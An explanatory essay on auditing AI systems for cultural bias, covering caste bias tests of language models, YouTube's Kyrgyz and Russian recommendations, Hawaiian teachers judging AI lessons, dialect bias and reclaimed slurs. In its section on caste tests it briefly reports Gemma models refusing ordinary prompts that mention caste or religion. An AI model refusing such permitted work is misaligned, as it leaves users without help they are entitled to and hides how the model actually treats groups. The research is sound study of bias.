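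A dataset can have the right columns and still attribute information to the wrong people. Indian women often borrow phones, so a phone's history may combine several people's activity. In door-to-door surveys, the male head of a household sometimes answers for the women, and the surveyor records his answers as theirs.

India also has its own ideas about fairness. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations, the constitutional quotas for Dalits, Adivasis and other disadvantaged groups, as a possible standard for algorithms. A quota can conflict with demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. If Dalits make up 5% of applicants and a tool selects every group at the same rate, they receive 5% of the places, which would fail a 15% quota.

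Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues go further in *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (2026). They argue that all fairness testing is culturally situated because its groups, measures and definitions of harm come mainly from Western traditions, and that it does more to present those values as universal than to achieve justice. The paper argues a position and presents no data. The Indian evidence supports its argument about groups and proxies, and the example of quotas suggests that standards vary too. But some of the arithmetic transfers, since the ratio of 0.33 in the hiring example comes from an American rule and still reveals the harm to Dalits.

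Consulting communities will not always settle which standard to use. Barcomb and colleagues acknowledge that communities' criteria can conflict. For example, one test might require a model to be fully transparent, while a community does not want knowledge it owns to be disclosed. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that making a model's outputs fair by local categories may be "window dressing" if the people it affects have no way to complain or get a decision changed.

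### Tests of caste bias in language models

Researchers have since tested language models for caste bias in several ways, the simplest of which is to ask for a name. In the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026), the auditor asked Grok, Gemini and Claude to complete sentences about jobs. All three chose surnames associated with dominant castes, such as Sharma, for the most intelligent engineer in an office. The auditor also asked who does "manual scavenging", the removal of human waste by hand, which India has banned but not eliminated. Gemini answered Kabir Verma, Claude answered Ramesh Kumar and Grok answered Ramesh Valmiki.

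Most foreigners would recognize these only as three Indian names, but an Indian reader is likely to know that Valmiki is the surname of communities forced into sanitation work. The audit was small and gives examples instead of rates, so it cannot show how often any of the models makes this association.

In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for bias by asking questions about two people, such as which of them was the criminal. They described people by their habits or appearance, such as wearing a janeu, a sacred thread associated with Brahmins. They avoided names because a name can mislead. Sameer, for instance, suggests a Hindu in some communities and a Muslim in others. In the main test, the text did not contain the answer, so the correct reply was that it was unknown.

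The bias score equals the number of stereotyped answers minus the number of opposite answers, divided by the number of questions. For example, a model would score 0.60 on 100 questions if it picked the stereotyped person 70 times, picked the other person 10 times and answered "unknown" 20 times.

The eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, averaged 0.05 when the text named people's groups and 0.31 when it only hinted at them. Caste was the worst of the six categories, averaging 0.60 for hints, compared with 0.43 for social class and 0.11 for religion. Two of the three closed models did better on caste, with Claude 4.5 Haiku scoring 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Instructions to be fair and five worked examples brought the open-weight models' scores close to zero in most categories but left caste at 0.23. Llama 3.3 70B still scored 0.56 on caste.

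An auditor who only named the groups would have missed much of this. Refusals can hide it too. *IndiCASA* (2025), a test of small open models on Indian stereotypes, found that Google's Gemma models often refused prompts that mentioned caste or religion. A refusal suggests that the developer trained the model to avoid the word, but it reveals little about how the model treats someone whose surname indicates their caste.

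The choice of hints also depended on local knowledge. Vedula and colleagues drew 140 candidates from a database of common-sense associations, asked online workers which group each one suggested, and kept the 60 on which the workers substantially agreed. For the 16 caste hints, they recruited ten workers in India. These workers could confirm that a hint was recognisable, but the researchers chose them by country, not caste, and people from different castes might have suggested other hints. Workers did not substantially agree on any of the candidate hints for race, so the benchmark does not cover race.

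In *Sima AIunty*, Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested how AI models judge potential marriage partners. They took 200 anonymous profiles from the Indian matrimonial site Shaadi.com and varied each one across five castes and five income levels, producing 5,000 versions. GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Qwen2 and BharatGPT rated each version from 1 to 10 for social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. They prompted the models to take the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste who was "open to love" but from a traditional family.

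The models rated matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. Ratings for matches between castes fell as the distance between the two castes grew, with an additional penalty for Dalits. For a Dalit man, for example, GPT-5-nano gave Shudra women an average rating of 5.65 and Brahmin women 4.63. Gemini's ratings differed most by caste, and Qwen's differed very little. BharatGPT also gave Dalits lower ratings, even though its developers tuned it for India.

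Classical Brahmanical texts tolerated marriage between a higher-caste man and a lower-caste woman but condemned the reverse, so the researchers planned to compare the two kinds of marriage for every pair of castes. An auditor who knew only how the castes were ranked would have had no reason to test the two kinds separately.

Some low ratings may not be harms. In a 2012 survey that Naik and colleagues cite, only about 5% of Indian marriages crossed caste lines, so a model that predicts a traditional family's disapproval may be right. The researchers say that the ratings do not show the models' preferences without such a prompt or what members of any caste believe. However, a matchmaking service that ranked candidates by these ratings would create a barrier to marriage across caste lines.

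Two further studies found similar bias. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, 2025) found higher bias scores when it compared Dalits and Shudras with dominant castes. Seth, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) audited the older GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias in *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, and noted that earlier work had focused on identities that matter in the Global North. The tests use different models and scores, so they cannot establish which model is worst, but because their results agree, one odd prompt is unlikely to explain the bias.

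### How far to divide

If "Asian" is too broad a category, "Dalit" may be too. Each caste contains many sub-castes, which divide further by region, religion, sex and income. A critic can object that an auditor who starts dividing groups has no principled place to stop, and that with enough subgroups every system will appear to discriminate against someone.

India's next census illustrates the practical problem. Nair (2026), in *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors*, reports that the census will let people describe their caste in their own words, and that officials have no legal authority to merge different entries afterwards. A member of a government panel on disadvantaged castes fears that without a standard list, the results could be as unusable as those of a caste survey in 2011. But a fixed list forces people into categories they might not choose.

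Sample size is one limit on how finely an audit can divide groups. Suppose the 100 Asian applicants in the hiring example included only five Dalits, and the tool selected one of them and 57 of the other 95. The ratio would still be 0.33, but a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in six. Dividing the five by region would be pointless. A researcher using invented profiles can avoid this limit by creating as many Dalit applicants as the test needs, but more comparisons would still bring more false alarms.

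An auditor can start with the groups that the law already recognizes. In India, for example, the constitution gives special recognition to Scheduled Castes, Scheduled Tribes and Other Backward Classes. A legal list works better as a minimum, because it can leave out relevant groups. The American list has no category for Dalits.

A third way to choose groups is to consult documented history. Sambasivan and colleagues cite earlier studies of caste discrimination in job applications, wages and farm loans. An auditor of lending software therefore has good reason to test for caste, but much less reason to test for every clan within a caste. This method is probably the best answer to the objection, since the auditor must have a reason for each comparison before seeing the results. But it favours groups that researchers have already studied, so an auditor may have to ask people directly to learn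 about the rest.

Overlapping categories also make it harder to tell which one a model is reacting to. A burka indicates both religion and sex, and a model that disfavours Dalits may be reacting partly to an association with poverty. In *IndiCASA*, bias scores for caste and social class were often close. Microsoft's Phi-3.5, for example, scored 32.5 for caste and 31.7 for class. The matrimonial study could separate caste from class because it varied caste and income independently.

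Recording a category can also endanger the people in it. Matrimonial sites let users search by caste, and Naik and colleagues say this has made an old basis for exclusion more explicit. Couples who marry across caste lines have faced violence, including murder. If a company records job applicants' castes so that an auditor can check for discrimination, a prejudiced manager could use the same records to discriminate. The danger may be greater for sexual orientation, which many people conceal for safety. Invented profiles let an auditor test a system without collecting data on anyone's identity.

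### Kyrgyz and Russian on YouTube

In Kyrgyzstan, parents worried about the division between languages. Russian was compulsory in Soviet schools and necessary for a good career, and it remains an official language. In *Empire Amplifier*, Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) examined whether YouTube prioritizes what they call colonial content, which here means videos in Russian. People in the region dispute whether Russian rule was colonial, but the audit's language counts do not depend on the answer.

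Members of the team had spent about eight months with 15 ethnic Kyrgyz families in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan's capital, and that work led to the audit. Many of the children answered in Russian when adults spoke to them in Kyrgyz. Caregivers blamed YouTube, and 70 of the 74 videos the researchers saw children watch were in Russian. But the children may have chosen Russian videos themselves, so the observations could not show whether YouTube was steering them toward Russian.

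The families' concerns led the researchers to compare Kyrgyz with Russian, and children with adults. The children found videos on the homepage, by searching and by tapping on suggestions, so the researchers tested all three. They also checked Google's list of popular children's searches against what they had seen in the homes, and could confirm 35 of the 59 terms.

Web browsers in Kyrgyzstan, programmed to imitate users, recorded YouTube's recommendations. Students in Bishkek then labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand, because no public software could identify spoken Kyrgyz.

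On the homepage, new users in Bishkek saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones. The results were similar in Kochkor, a village in a region with almost no native Russian speakers, where a slight lead for Russian fell just short of statistical significance. Searches showed a clearer difference. Children's topics returned more Russian videos than adults' topics did, even though the researchers had translated every search term into both languages. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as TikTok and Minecraft, mostly returned Russian results, while words that exist only in Kyrgyz mostly returned Kyrgyz ones.

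The browsing test only partly confirmed the caregivers' suspicion, because YouTube drew a simulated child away from Kyrgyz videos but not mainly towards Russian ones. After the child had watched ten Kyrgyz children's videos, YouTube at first recommended mainly Kyrgyz videos. Eight steps later, it was recommending English videos, and videos without any words, more often than Kyrgyz ones. Escher and colleagues report no such lead for Russian videos at that point. One family had already seen something similar. After they blocked popular Russian bloggers, their children watched almost everything in English. Simulated adults who watched Kyrgyz videos kept getting Kyrgyz recommendations.

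The families' habits also suggested a remedy. Many families shared phones and televisions, so the researchers simulated a parent who watched Kyrgyz videos and then handed the device to a child who also watched them. Kyrgyz remained more common than Russian or English at all eight steps.

The audit did not identify why YouTube behaves this way. A shortage of Kyrgyz videos probably isn't the reason, since two channels alone offered more than 1,300 hours of children's programmes in the language. The greater popularity of Russian and English videos may be part of the reason. Because the audit used simulated users, it also cannot show whether recommendations change how real children speak.

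The researchers later repeated the audit in Algeria, a former French colony, where they expected YouTube to favour French. YouTube most often recommended recitations of the Quran. They had not done comparable work with Algerian families, and concluded that they could not interpret the result without knowing more about local concerns.

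## Judging whether words and images demean a group

An auditor who has picked the right groups still has to read what the system writes about them, or look at what it draws, and decide whether it demeans them. That depends on what the output means to the people it portrays, which an outsider may not know. There are at least five things to look for, and each needs its own test:

- Factual error: the output is false. The auditor asks an image generator for the Lotus Tower in Colombo, Sri Lanka, and compares the result with a photograph.
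- Stereotype: the output gives members of a group the traits that other people expect of them. The auditor asks for pictures of people in Hawai'i, without mentioning clothes, and counts the hula skirts.
- Erasure: the output leaves out a group, or things its members would expect to see. The auditor asks for street scenes in Pakistan and checks whether any of them include women.
- One-sided history: each statement may be true, but the selection favours one party. The auditor asks what Captain Cook did in Hawai'i and checks whether the answer mentions the harm his visit caused.
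- Insult: the output treats someone with contempt, openly or by implication. The auditor gives a model two messages that mean the same thing in different dialects and asks it to describe the writers.

An auditor needs only a photograph to settle the first test. For the others, the auditor has to know which clothes are a cliché, who would normally be on the street, and what a short history should mention.

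### Teachers in Hawai'i

Public schools in Hawai'i have to teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many teachers there now prepare lessons with AI. For *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), Zhao, Cha and colleagues held four one-hour workshops with 22 public school educators in March 2025, at two elementary schools on O'ahu. One of the schools has a programme taught in Hawaiian. Fifteen of the 22 educators had already used AI in their teaching. The researchers gave a short talk on AI and its biases, asked the teachers about their experience and showed them outputs from ChatGPT and Gemini. The teachers then sketched tools they would want for checking such outputs.

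One output was a maths puzzle for fifth-graders in Honolulu. Malia picked 4 more pineapples than Leilani, Leilani picked twice as many as Kai, and altogether they picked 28. Anyone who solves the puzzle will notice the error, because Kai would have picked 4.8 pineapples. But an outsider who corrected the numbers would probably think the puzzle harmless.

Many of the teachers saw another problem, because they associate pineapples with the colonisation of Hawai'i. A group of mainly American and European residents overthrew Queen Lili'uokalani in 1893, and the United States annexed the islands five years later. Plantation companies then planted large areas with pineapples. One teacher said that pineapples "don't represent us at all". The teachers would have preferred something from their pupils' lives, such as *kalo* (taro).

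Most participants found the puzzle offensive, but some in the second workshop, which had only four people, said they "don't see it being biased". Participants in that workshop had also never heard of the *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, so they struggled to judge an AI image that misrepresented one. A Native Hawaiian teacher in another workshop rejected the image and predicted that new arrivals from the US mainland would use it "without thinking twice". Many teachers in the state moved there recently, so an auditor who recruited "teachers in Hawai'i" would not necessarily get people who know its history.

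Zhao and colleagues sorted the teachers' concerns about culture into five kinds:

| Kind of misrepresentation | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|
| Incorrect content | ChatGPT confused two traditional stories about Maui, one about finding the islands and one about the sun |
| Superficial references to the culture | Pineapples in a maths puzzle |
| Western narratives | Accounts of US rule that leave out Queen Lili'uokalani's side |
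| Lack of diversity | Classroom pictures with only Polynesian children, though one teacher put the white share of pupils at her school at about 30% |
| Living culture shown as history | *Hukilau*, a traditional way of fishing, drawn as an old-fashioned line drawing |

The classroom pictures show why an auditor needs to know the place as well as the group. An auditor worried about erasure might have counted the Polynesian faces and approved the images, but the teachers thought the images left out much of the population of one of the most ethnically mixed states in the country.

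Checking facts one at a time would also have missed the problem with ChatGPT's answer about Captain Cook. ChatGPT correctly wrote that Hawaiians at first welcomed Cook, that tensions grew, and that he died in Hawai'i in 1779. But it left out that Cook tried to kidnap Kalani'ōpu'u, the ruling chief of Hawai'i island, and that his crew brought diseases that killed thousands of Hawaiians.

The teachers proposed three kinds of audit tool. With the first, a user could trace the genealogy of a source, meaning who wrote it, who taught the author and who taught that teacher. An ordinary citation would not be enough, because Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate versions, so there is often no single correct text to compare with the output. One teacher said, "You're always going back to who was their teacher?"

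The second tool would show which perspectives an answer contains and which are missing. Zhao and colleagues warn that it could present a false account of colonial history as just another point of view. The third would let teachers and pupils flag a suspicious passage and say what kind of bias they thought it showed. The teachers wanted pupils to learn from flagging passages, and they cared more about whether a particular lesson was fit to use than about getting the AI company to improve its model.

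A genealogy tool would need a collection of trusted sources, and someone would have to control that collection. Teachers in the immersion programme were already afraid to put their materials online because hostile people might misuse them. One workshop wanted state education officials in charge, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to leave it to each school. The researchers had planned to build a general-purpose tool, but they came to think it would flatten differences in local knowledge, so they published a design instead.

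The study therefore doesn't show that such tools help people find more bias. It also had no comparison group of outsiders. The teachers volunteered, had just heard a talk about bias, and were looking at a puzzle the researchers already considered offensive. These conditions probably made objections more likely, which makes the dissent in the second workshop more informative.

### Image generators in South Asia

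Researchers at Google have asked people in South Asia to judge AI-generated pictures of their own cultures. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, concluded that image generators can reproduce an outsider's view of the region. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, then studied how people reach such judgements. They recruited 15 people in India and 11 each in Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Each participant wrote prompts about places and events they knew, such as a group of Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. Participants commented on the resulting pictures alone, then discussed them in a four-hour workshop.

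The word "thick" comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink records that an eye closed, while a thick one explains whether the person was flirting, sharing a secret or making fun of someone else's wink. Qadri and colleagues argue that most tests of AI images are thin, because they measure what is in the picture but not what it means to people from the place shown.

The participants' comments fell into five groups. They pointed out incorrect objects, such as a badly drawn Lotus Tower, and missing ones, such as beaches, post offices and railway stations, which never appeared in pictures of Sri Lanka. They asked whether details were specific enough. For example, one Indian participant could tell from a sari which region a picture suggested. They noticed combinations that made no sense, including boats at a Sikh temple where nobody goes boating, and women dressed for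 a picnic at a press club where women go to protest. They also objected to what some pictures implied. A Pakistani man complained that every man had a beard, which he associated with Western stereotypes.

Participants sometimes couldn't explain what was wrong with a picture and said only that it had "a vibe". This is a problem for an auditor because readers can't check a vibe, but further questions may uncover something they can check. For example, whether people go boating at a particular temple is a matter of fact, though a foreign auditor might not think to ask about it.

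Local knowledge also changed what participants meant by diversity. A woman from Kashmir said that developers elsewhere might include Muslims to make their pictures more diverse, but that Muslims are the majority in Kashmir. To her, a diverse set of Kashmiri women would include Muslims without hijabs and women who are not Muslim.

People from the same country also had gaps in their knowledge. In the Pakistani workshop, one participant described the egg-breaking contests with which people in Skardu celebrate the festival of Nauroz, and another had never heard of Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Participants could fill such gaps by talking, but they could not settle every disagreement that way. Some participants wanted pictures of Pakistan to look modern, to counter the stereotype of a backward country, while others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles left in.

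Participants believed that foreigners would be worse at judging the pictures, and one admitted that he would be bad at judging pictures of Africa. Qadri and colleagues did not give the same pictures to outsiders, so their study shows what people from a place can notice, but not how much of it a well-read outsider would miss. They also accept that thick evaluation is slow and hard to scale, and recommend combining it with thin tests where a picture has a clear right answer. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) proposes using language models to produce thick descriptions in large numbers.

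### How researchers collect stereotypes

Workshops are too slow for testing thousands of outputs, so auditors often use a ready-made collection of stereotypes. One common way to build a collection is to start with a language model. *SeeGULL* (2023) used one to generate associations between groups and traits, on the theory that the model had absorbed many stereotypes from its training text. Since the model also generated associations that nobody holds, *SeeGULL* asked raters around the world which ones were real stereotypes.

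*SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani and Dev, 2024) extended the method beyond English, because translating English collections misses stereotypes that exist only in other languages and places. It contains 25,861 annotated stereotypes from 23 combinations of language and country. An association could enter the collection if just one of three raters called it a stereotype.

Listing an association as a stereotype when at least one of three raters recognises it captures more stereotypes that only some people know, but also adds more false entries. If 30% of raters would recognise a certain regional stereotype, the chance that at least one of three recognises it is 66%, compared with 22% for at least two. But if raters also mistake a meaningless association for a stereotype 10% of the time, 27% of meaningless associations would be listed under the one-rater rule, compared with 3% if two raters had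 to agree. The published data include the ratings, so an auditor can apply a stricter rule.

The other way is to start with people. *SHADES* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) gathered 304 stereotypes from 37 regions, translated them into 16 languages, and labelled each with the places and languages where people recognise it. *RedVox* (2026), a test of speech models, used these labels to select 181 stereotypes that applied to the five languages it studied.

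Each stereotype in SHADES also comes with a template, so an auditor can swap in another group and see whether the model's response changes. This doesn't always work. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) gives the example "Working women can't be good mothers". If the sentence is about men, "mothers" has to become "fathers", so the two versions differ in more than the group. Dropping sentences like this one and those with an unsuitable word order left the study with 194 of the 304 stereotypes in English and 158 in Chinese.

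For *SAFARI* (2026), 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa contributed 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 in 15 local languages. More than half of those in English concern ethnic groups within those countries. A language model could have generated some of these, but it is unlikely to produce stereotypes that people mostly pass on in conversation.

Both methods face the objection that a dataset fixes a culture's meanings in place. Communications of the ACM's *Confusing the Map for the Territory* compares datasets to maps, which are useful as long as nobody mistakes them for the land. Meanings change and depend on who is speaking. Social media platforms have censored the Arabic word "shaheed" ("martyr") as harmful, although people also use it for someone who has died of an illness. The essay proposes that datasets record who labelled each item and in what context, and that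 they allow several meanings at once. An Akan drum from West Africa, for example, may recall the slave trade to some people and be part of ordinary social life to others.

Stereotypes change, which is a good reason not to treat an old collection of them as a permanent answer key, but a weaker reason not to use one at all. If a model repeats a stereotype that people in Kenya reported in 2026, the auditor has a useful finding, even if Kenyans' views have changed by 2036. But a model that avoids every stereotype on the list may still repeat one that became common after the list was made.

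### Dialect

Many Black Americans speak African American English, a variety of English with its own grammar. In this variety, "She be working" means she works regularly, not that she is working now. Readers who don't know the rule may think the sentence is a mistake.

Sap, Card and colleagues showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) how this unfamiliarity can bias software. Developers had trained hate speech detectors on tweets labelled by raters, who marked tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets. Detectors trained on these labels were up to twice as likely to classify tweets by Black Americans as offensive as tweets by others. Raters were less likely to find a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

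Later detectors still have this problem. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used classifier. On average, it rated text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English, and its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

A chatbot can associate a dialect with negative traits without calling it toxic. To detect this, researchers borrowed the matched-guise method from linguistics, in which listeners hear the same message in two dialects and describe the speaker. In 2024 Hofmann and colleagues gave language models pairs of texts that had the same meaning but differed in dialect, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. As Abdullah and Orji (2026) recount in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, most of the models associated African American English with traits more negative than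 any stereotype of African Americans that psychologists had recorded since the 1930s. The same models were comparatively positive about African Americans when the text named the race. Training with human feedback had taught the models to avoid open racism but had not removed their associations with dialect.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model. The models rated 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. When they were given one tweet at a time, they generally rated the standard English version better, though most differences were small or moderate. When they were given both versions together, as a model that ranks job applicants might be, the differences usually grew. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect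 was about 52% larger.

Unlike Hofmann and colleagues, they found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse. An auditor who tested only one tweet at a time, or only tweets with no dialect label, could have underestimated the bias. However, comparing the tweets side by side did not consistently increase the bias in other versions of Llama. The largest differences in the one-at-a-time test were for articulateness, incoherence and lack of sophistication. A model might base those ratings on how closely a tweet follows standard grammar, but that doesn't explain ratings of stupidity or laziness. All three models date from 2024, so the results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

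Abdullah and Orji extended the method to Nigeria. They put 260 sentences into standard American English, African American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked ten open-weight models to complete a description of the speaker as a tenant, neighbour or roommate. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after standard American English, and 13% more probable after Pidgin. They were about 15% less probable after Nigerian Standard English, which suggests that the models respond to a dialect's prestige as well as to its speakers' race or nationality.

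The word that rose most for African American English speakers as neighbours was "shady", and for Pidgin speakers it was "foreign". The researchers had to know how landlords and neighbours exclude people to put "foreign" on the list, because the word isn't an insult in itself.

The evidence of bias is stronger for African American English than for Pidgin. Positive adjectives became less probable after African American English but more probable after Pidgin. For roommates, the probabilities of "loud" and "quiet" rose by nearly the same amount. The models may just have been less certain how to continue an unfamiliar kind of text. The effects were small overall, and the Nigerian sentences came from a language model, although two Nigerian speakers checked them.

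A shortage of examples may be part of the cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also reports that reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during training, often score standard English higher.

### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have taken words that others used to degrade them and made them signs of pride or friendship. "Queer" is now an ordinary term in many settings. Software that reacts to the word alone will flag harmless posts by the people it is supposed to protect. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective, a widely used moderation tool that its makers are retiring, correctly flagged 87 texts as hate speech against gay people and wrongly flagged 508 others. One harmless sentence that detectors flagged began "Gay people are awesome".

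Slurs are harder to judge, because the same post can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) gave 300 social media posts to 21 raters, most of them connected with AI research. Black raters judged posts with the n-word, LGBTQIA+ raters judged posts with the f-word (a slur for gay men), and women judged posts with the b-word. They said whether each use was derogatory or reclaimed, whether they would want software to report it if the writer belonged to the group, and whether they would want it reported if the writer did not.

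The raters often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement on whether a use was derogatory was 0.33 for the b-word, 0.27 for the f-word and 0.19 for the n-word. They agreed even less about whether a slur was reclaimed. They disagreed partly because they saw only the text, without the writer's profile or the conversation around it. In interviews, they also described different personal histories with the words.

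Chance and colleagues then compared the raters' answers with Perspective's scores. For posts containing the n-word, Perspective's score differed from the share of raters who would report the post by an average of 0.14 when the raters assumed that the writer was not Black, and 0.42 when they assumed that the writer was Black. Perspective in effect scored every use of the word as if the writer were not Black. It also gave high scores to a post that quoted a song by the Black rapper Noname, and to one about smoking that used the f-word as British slang for cigarettes.

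*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used the same posts to test four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, and four systems built for moderation. The systems' agreement with the raters' majority view ranged from slightly worse than chance to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better than that, and only after the researchers added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt.

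Definitions helped some systems and made others worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved most after the researchers told it that reclaimed language does not violate its policy. But it also became more lenient toward derogatory posts, so it was little better at distinguishing them from reclaimed language.

Chance and Chang conclude that the systems fail most on language reclaimed in Black communities, but the low scores for the n-word may reflect the labels as much as the systems. The raters agreed no better than chance on whether a use of the word was reclaimed, so a system could hardly have agreed with their majority view. The result for WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, doesn't depend on whether any one post was labeled correctly, because it flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs. Its developers designed it mainly to screen requests to chatbots, but a platform that used it on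 posts would silence all such speech.

### Coded hostility

Hostile speech can also look harmless. In some French online forums, people get past automatic filters by writing "Suédois" (Swedes) as a sarcastic code for people of North African or Middle Eastern descent. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a post saying that something costs no more than "teachers and Swedes". GPT-4o-mini explained the post as a comparison of prices. According to the paper, a human rater who didn't know the code would probably make the same mistake.

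Images raise the same difficulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on a picture of a border patrol agent with a distressed immigrant family and the caption "family trip in Mexico". Qwen2 and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, classified it as not hateful. Qwen2's response described the scene accurately and mentioned that the caption might be ironic, but did not identify the joke as offensive.

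*IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, describes researchers' 2023 glossary of about 300 dog whistles, expressions with a second meaning that only some listeners will catch. Language models explained the hidden meanings better when the prompt defined the term "dog whistle". But a glossary goes out of date, because people who want to avoid filters have a reason to change their vocabulary once others recognise it.

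Belonging to the targeted group helps less here than it does with reclaimed slurs. A Frenchwoman of Algerian descent who has never visited these forums may not know what "Suédois" means on them, but a moderator or researcher who reads them every day will. An auditor can check the meaning by collecting posts that use the word and seeing whether they make sense if it refers to people from Sweden.

### Is offence just subjective?

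A developer might reply that offence is in the eye of the beholder, and that an audit which reports it only records someone's feelings. The disagreements among teachers in Hawai'i and among raters of slurs give this objection some force. But a judgement that an output is offensive usually rests on several claims, and an auditor can check some of them:

| Claim | How to check it | What remains a matter of judgement |
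|---|---|---|
| Pineapple plantations were part of the colonisation of Hawai'i | Historical records | Whether a maths puzzle should avoid the subject |
| "Suédois" is a code for North Africans | How people use the word in the forum | What the writer of one ambiguous post intended |
| A model thinks less of people who write in a certain dialect | Pairs of texts with the same meaning | How large a difference is acceptable |
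| People in the group object to a picture | A survey of the group | Whose view should count if they disagree |

Two people may also disagree because one of them lacks information, and an auditor can test for this by supplying it and asking again. Sap and colleagues did something similar by telling raters which dialect a tweet was in, which made them less likely to call it offensive. Zhao and colleagues could have told the doubters in the second workshop about the plantations. The disagreement would have been about history if the doubters had then changed their minds, and about values if they had still seen nothing wrong with the puzzle.

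Such a test would not have settled the argument about pictures of Pakistan, because everyone in the workshop knew that the country has stray cats and electricity poles. One participant said that ambassadors would want these removed from the pictures, but that "we" would want to keep them.

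## Lived experience as a source of knowledge

The teachers in Hawai'i and the workshop participants in South Asia noticed problems that a foreign auditor could easily have missed. Cases like these are the usual reason for saying that a fairness audit should include members of the groups an AI system might harm. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Only people who know how others treat a group can reliably recognise some of the harms an AI system does to it.
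2. Members of the group tend to know this better than outsiders.
3. Outsiders seldom acquire the knowledge.
4. Therefore, audits without members will miss harms.

The first step is plausible if it is limited to some harms. When a model gives a sanitation worker the surname Valmiki, a reader has to know what the name signifies in India to see the problem, whereas the bias in the US health care algorithm appeared only in aggregate data. Philosophers have argued about the next two steps since the 1970s, mostly in debates over standpoint theory.

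### Standpoint theory

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* traces the idea to Hegel, who thought that slaves were better placed than their masters to understand oppression. Marx, Engels and Lukács applied this to workers and the owners of capital. Feminist scholars such as Nancy Hartsock and Dorothy Smith later applied it to women, and Patricia Hill Collins to Black women in particular. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, lists four claims that standpoint theorists tend to make in some combination:

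- Situated knowledge: what people know depends partly on their position in society.
- Inversion: people whom society disadvantages have some advantages when it comes to knowledge.
- Achievement: nobody gets a critical understanding of oppression automatically, because it takes work.
- The methodological imperative: at least some research should start from the lives of disadvantaged people.

The philosopher Terri Elliot gives an example in which one person walks up to a building and sees an entrance, while another arrives in a wheelchair and sees a flight of stairs with no ramp. The two know different things about the building because of their situations, and the wheelchair user knows more about what is wrong with it. But she may attribute the stairs to bad luck. She would probably have to talk with other disabled people and read some building regulations to see that architects and officials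 have long assumed that everyone can climb stairs. A researcher studying access to buildings would do well to start with people who can't get in.

The wheelchair user's view of the stairs is part of her perspective, the way the world looks from her position. Everyone has a perspective, but a standpoint is a critical understanding of how a group is disadvantaged. People reach it by reflection, usually together, so many theorists speak of a feminist standpoint rather than a women's standpoint. A woman can lack a feminist standpoint, and theorists disagree about whether a man can have one.

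Tilton points out that standpoint theorists widely reject the view that oppressed people are automatically right about oppression, though critics often attribute it to them. That view cannot explain why some members of oppressed groups accept the ideas that others use to justify their treatment. Auditors can still easily make this mistake in practice. If a company recruits ten Dalit raters on the basis of caste alone, it obtains ten perspectives but may not obtain a standpoint.

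### Whether members know more

In *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, Toole (2023) defends the inversion claim by comparing it with ordinary cases in which one person is better placed to know something. Two friends work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 and the other $45. If both have seen the bill, are sober, and have been right equally often in the past, neither has reason to assume the other made the mistake. But if one never looked at the bill, she has less evidence, and if she has drunk too much, she is worse at reasoning from it.

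Toole argues that oppression can give people more evidence about discrimination, because they encounter it more often, and that they may interpret this evidence better because they are in the habit of looking for it. They also have to learn how more powerful people see the world, while the powerful can usually get by without learning how oppressed people see it. For example, Māori had to learn English to survive colonisation, but the colonisers did not have to learn Māori.

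Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, used network models to simulate a related process. When a dominant group ignored or discounted what a marginalised group reported, the marginalised group gained several advantages in what it learned. This makes sense, since the marginalised group can still use everyone's evidence while the dominant group relies mainly on its own. The simulations show that an advantage could arise this way, but not how large it is among real people.

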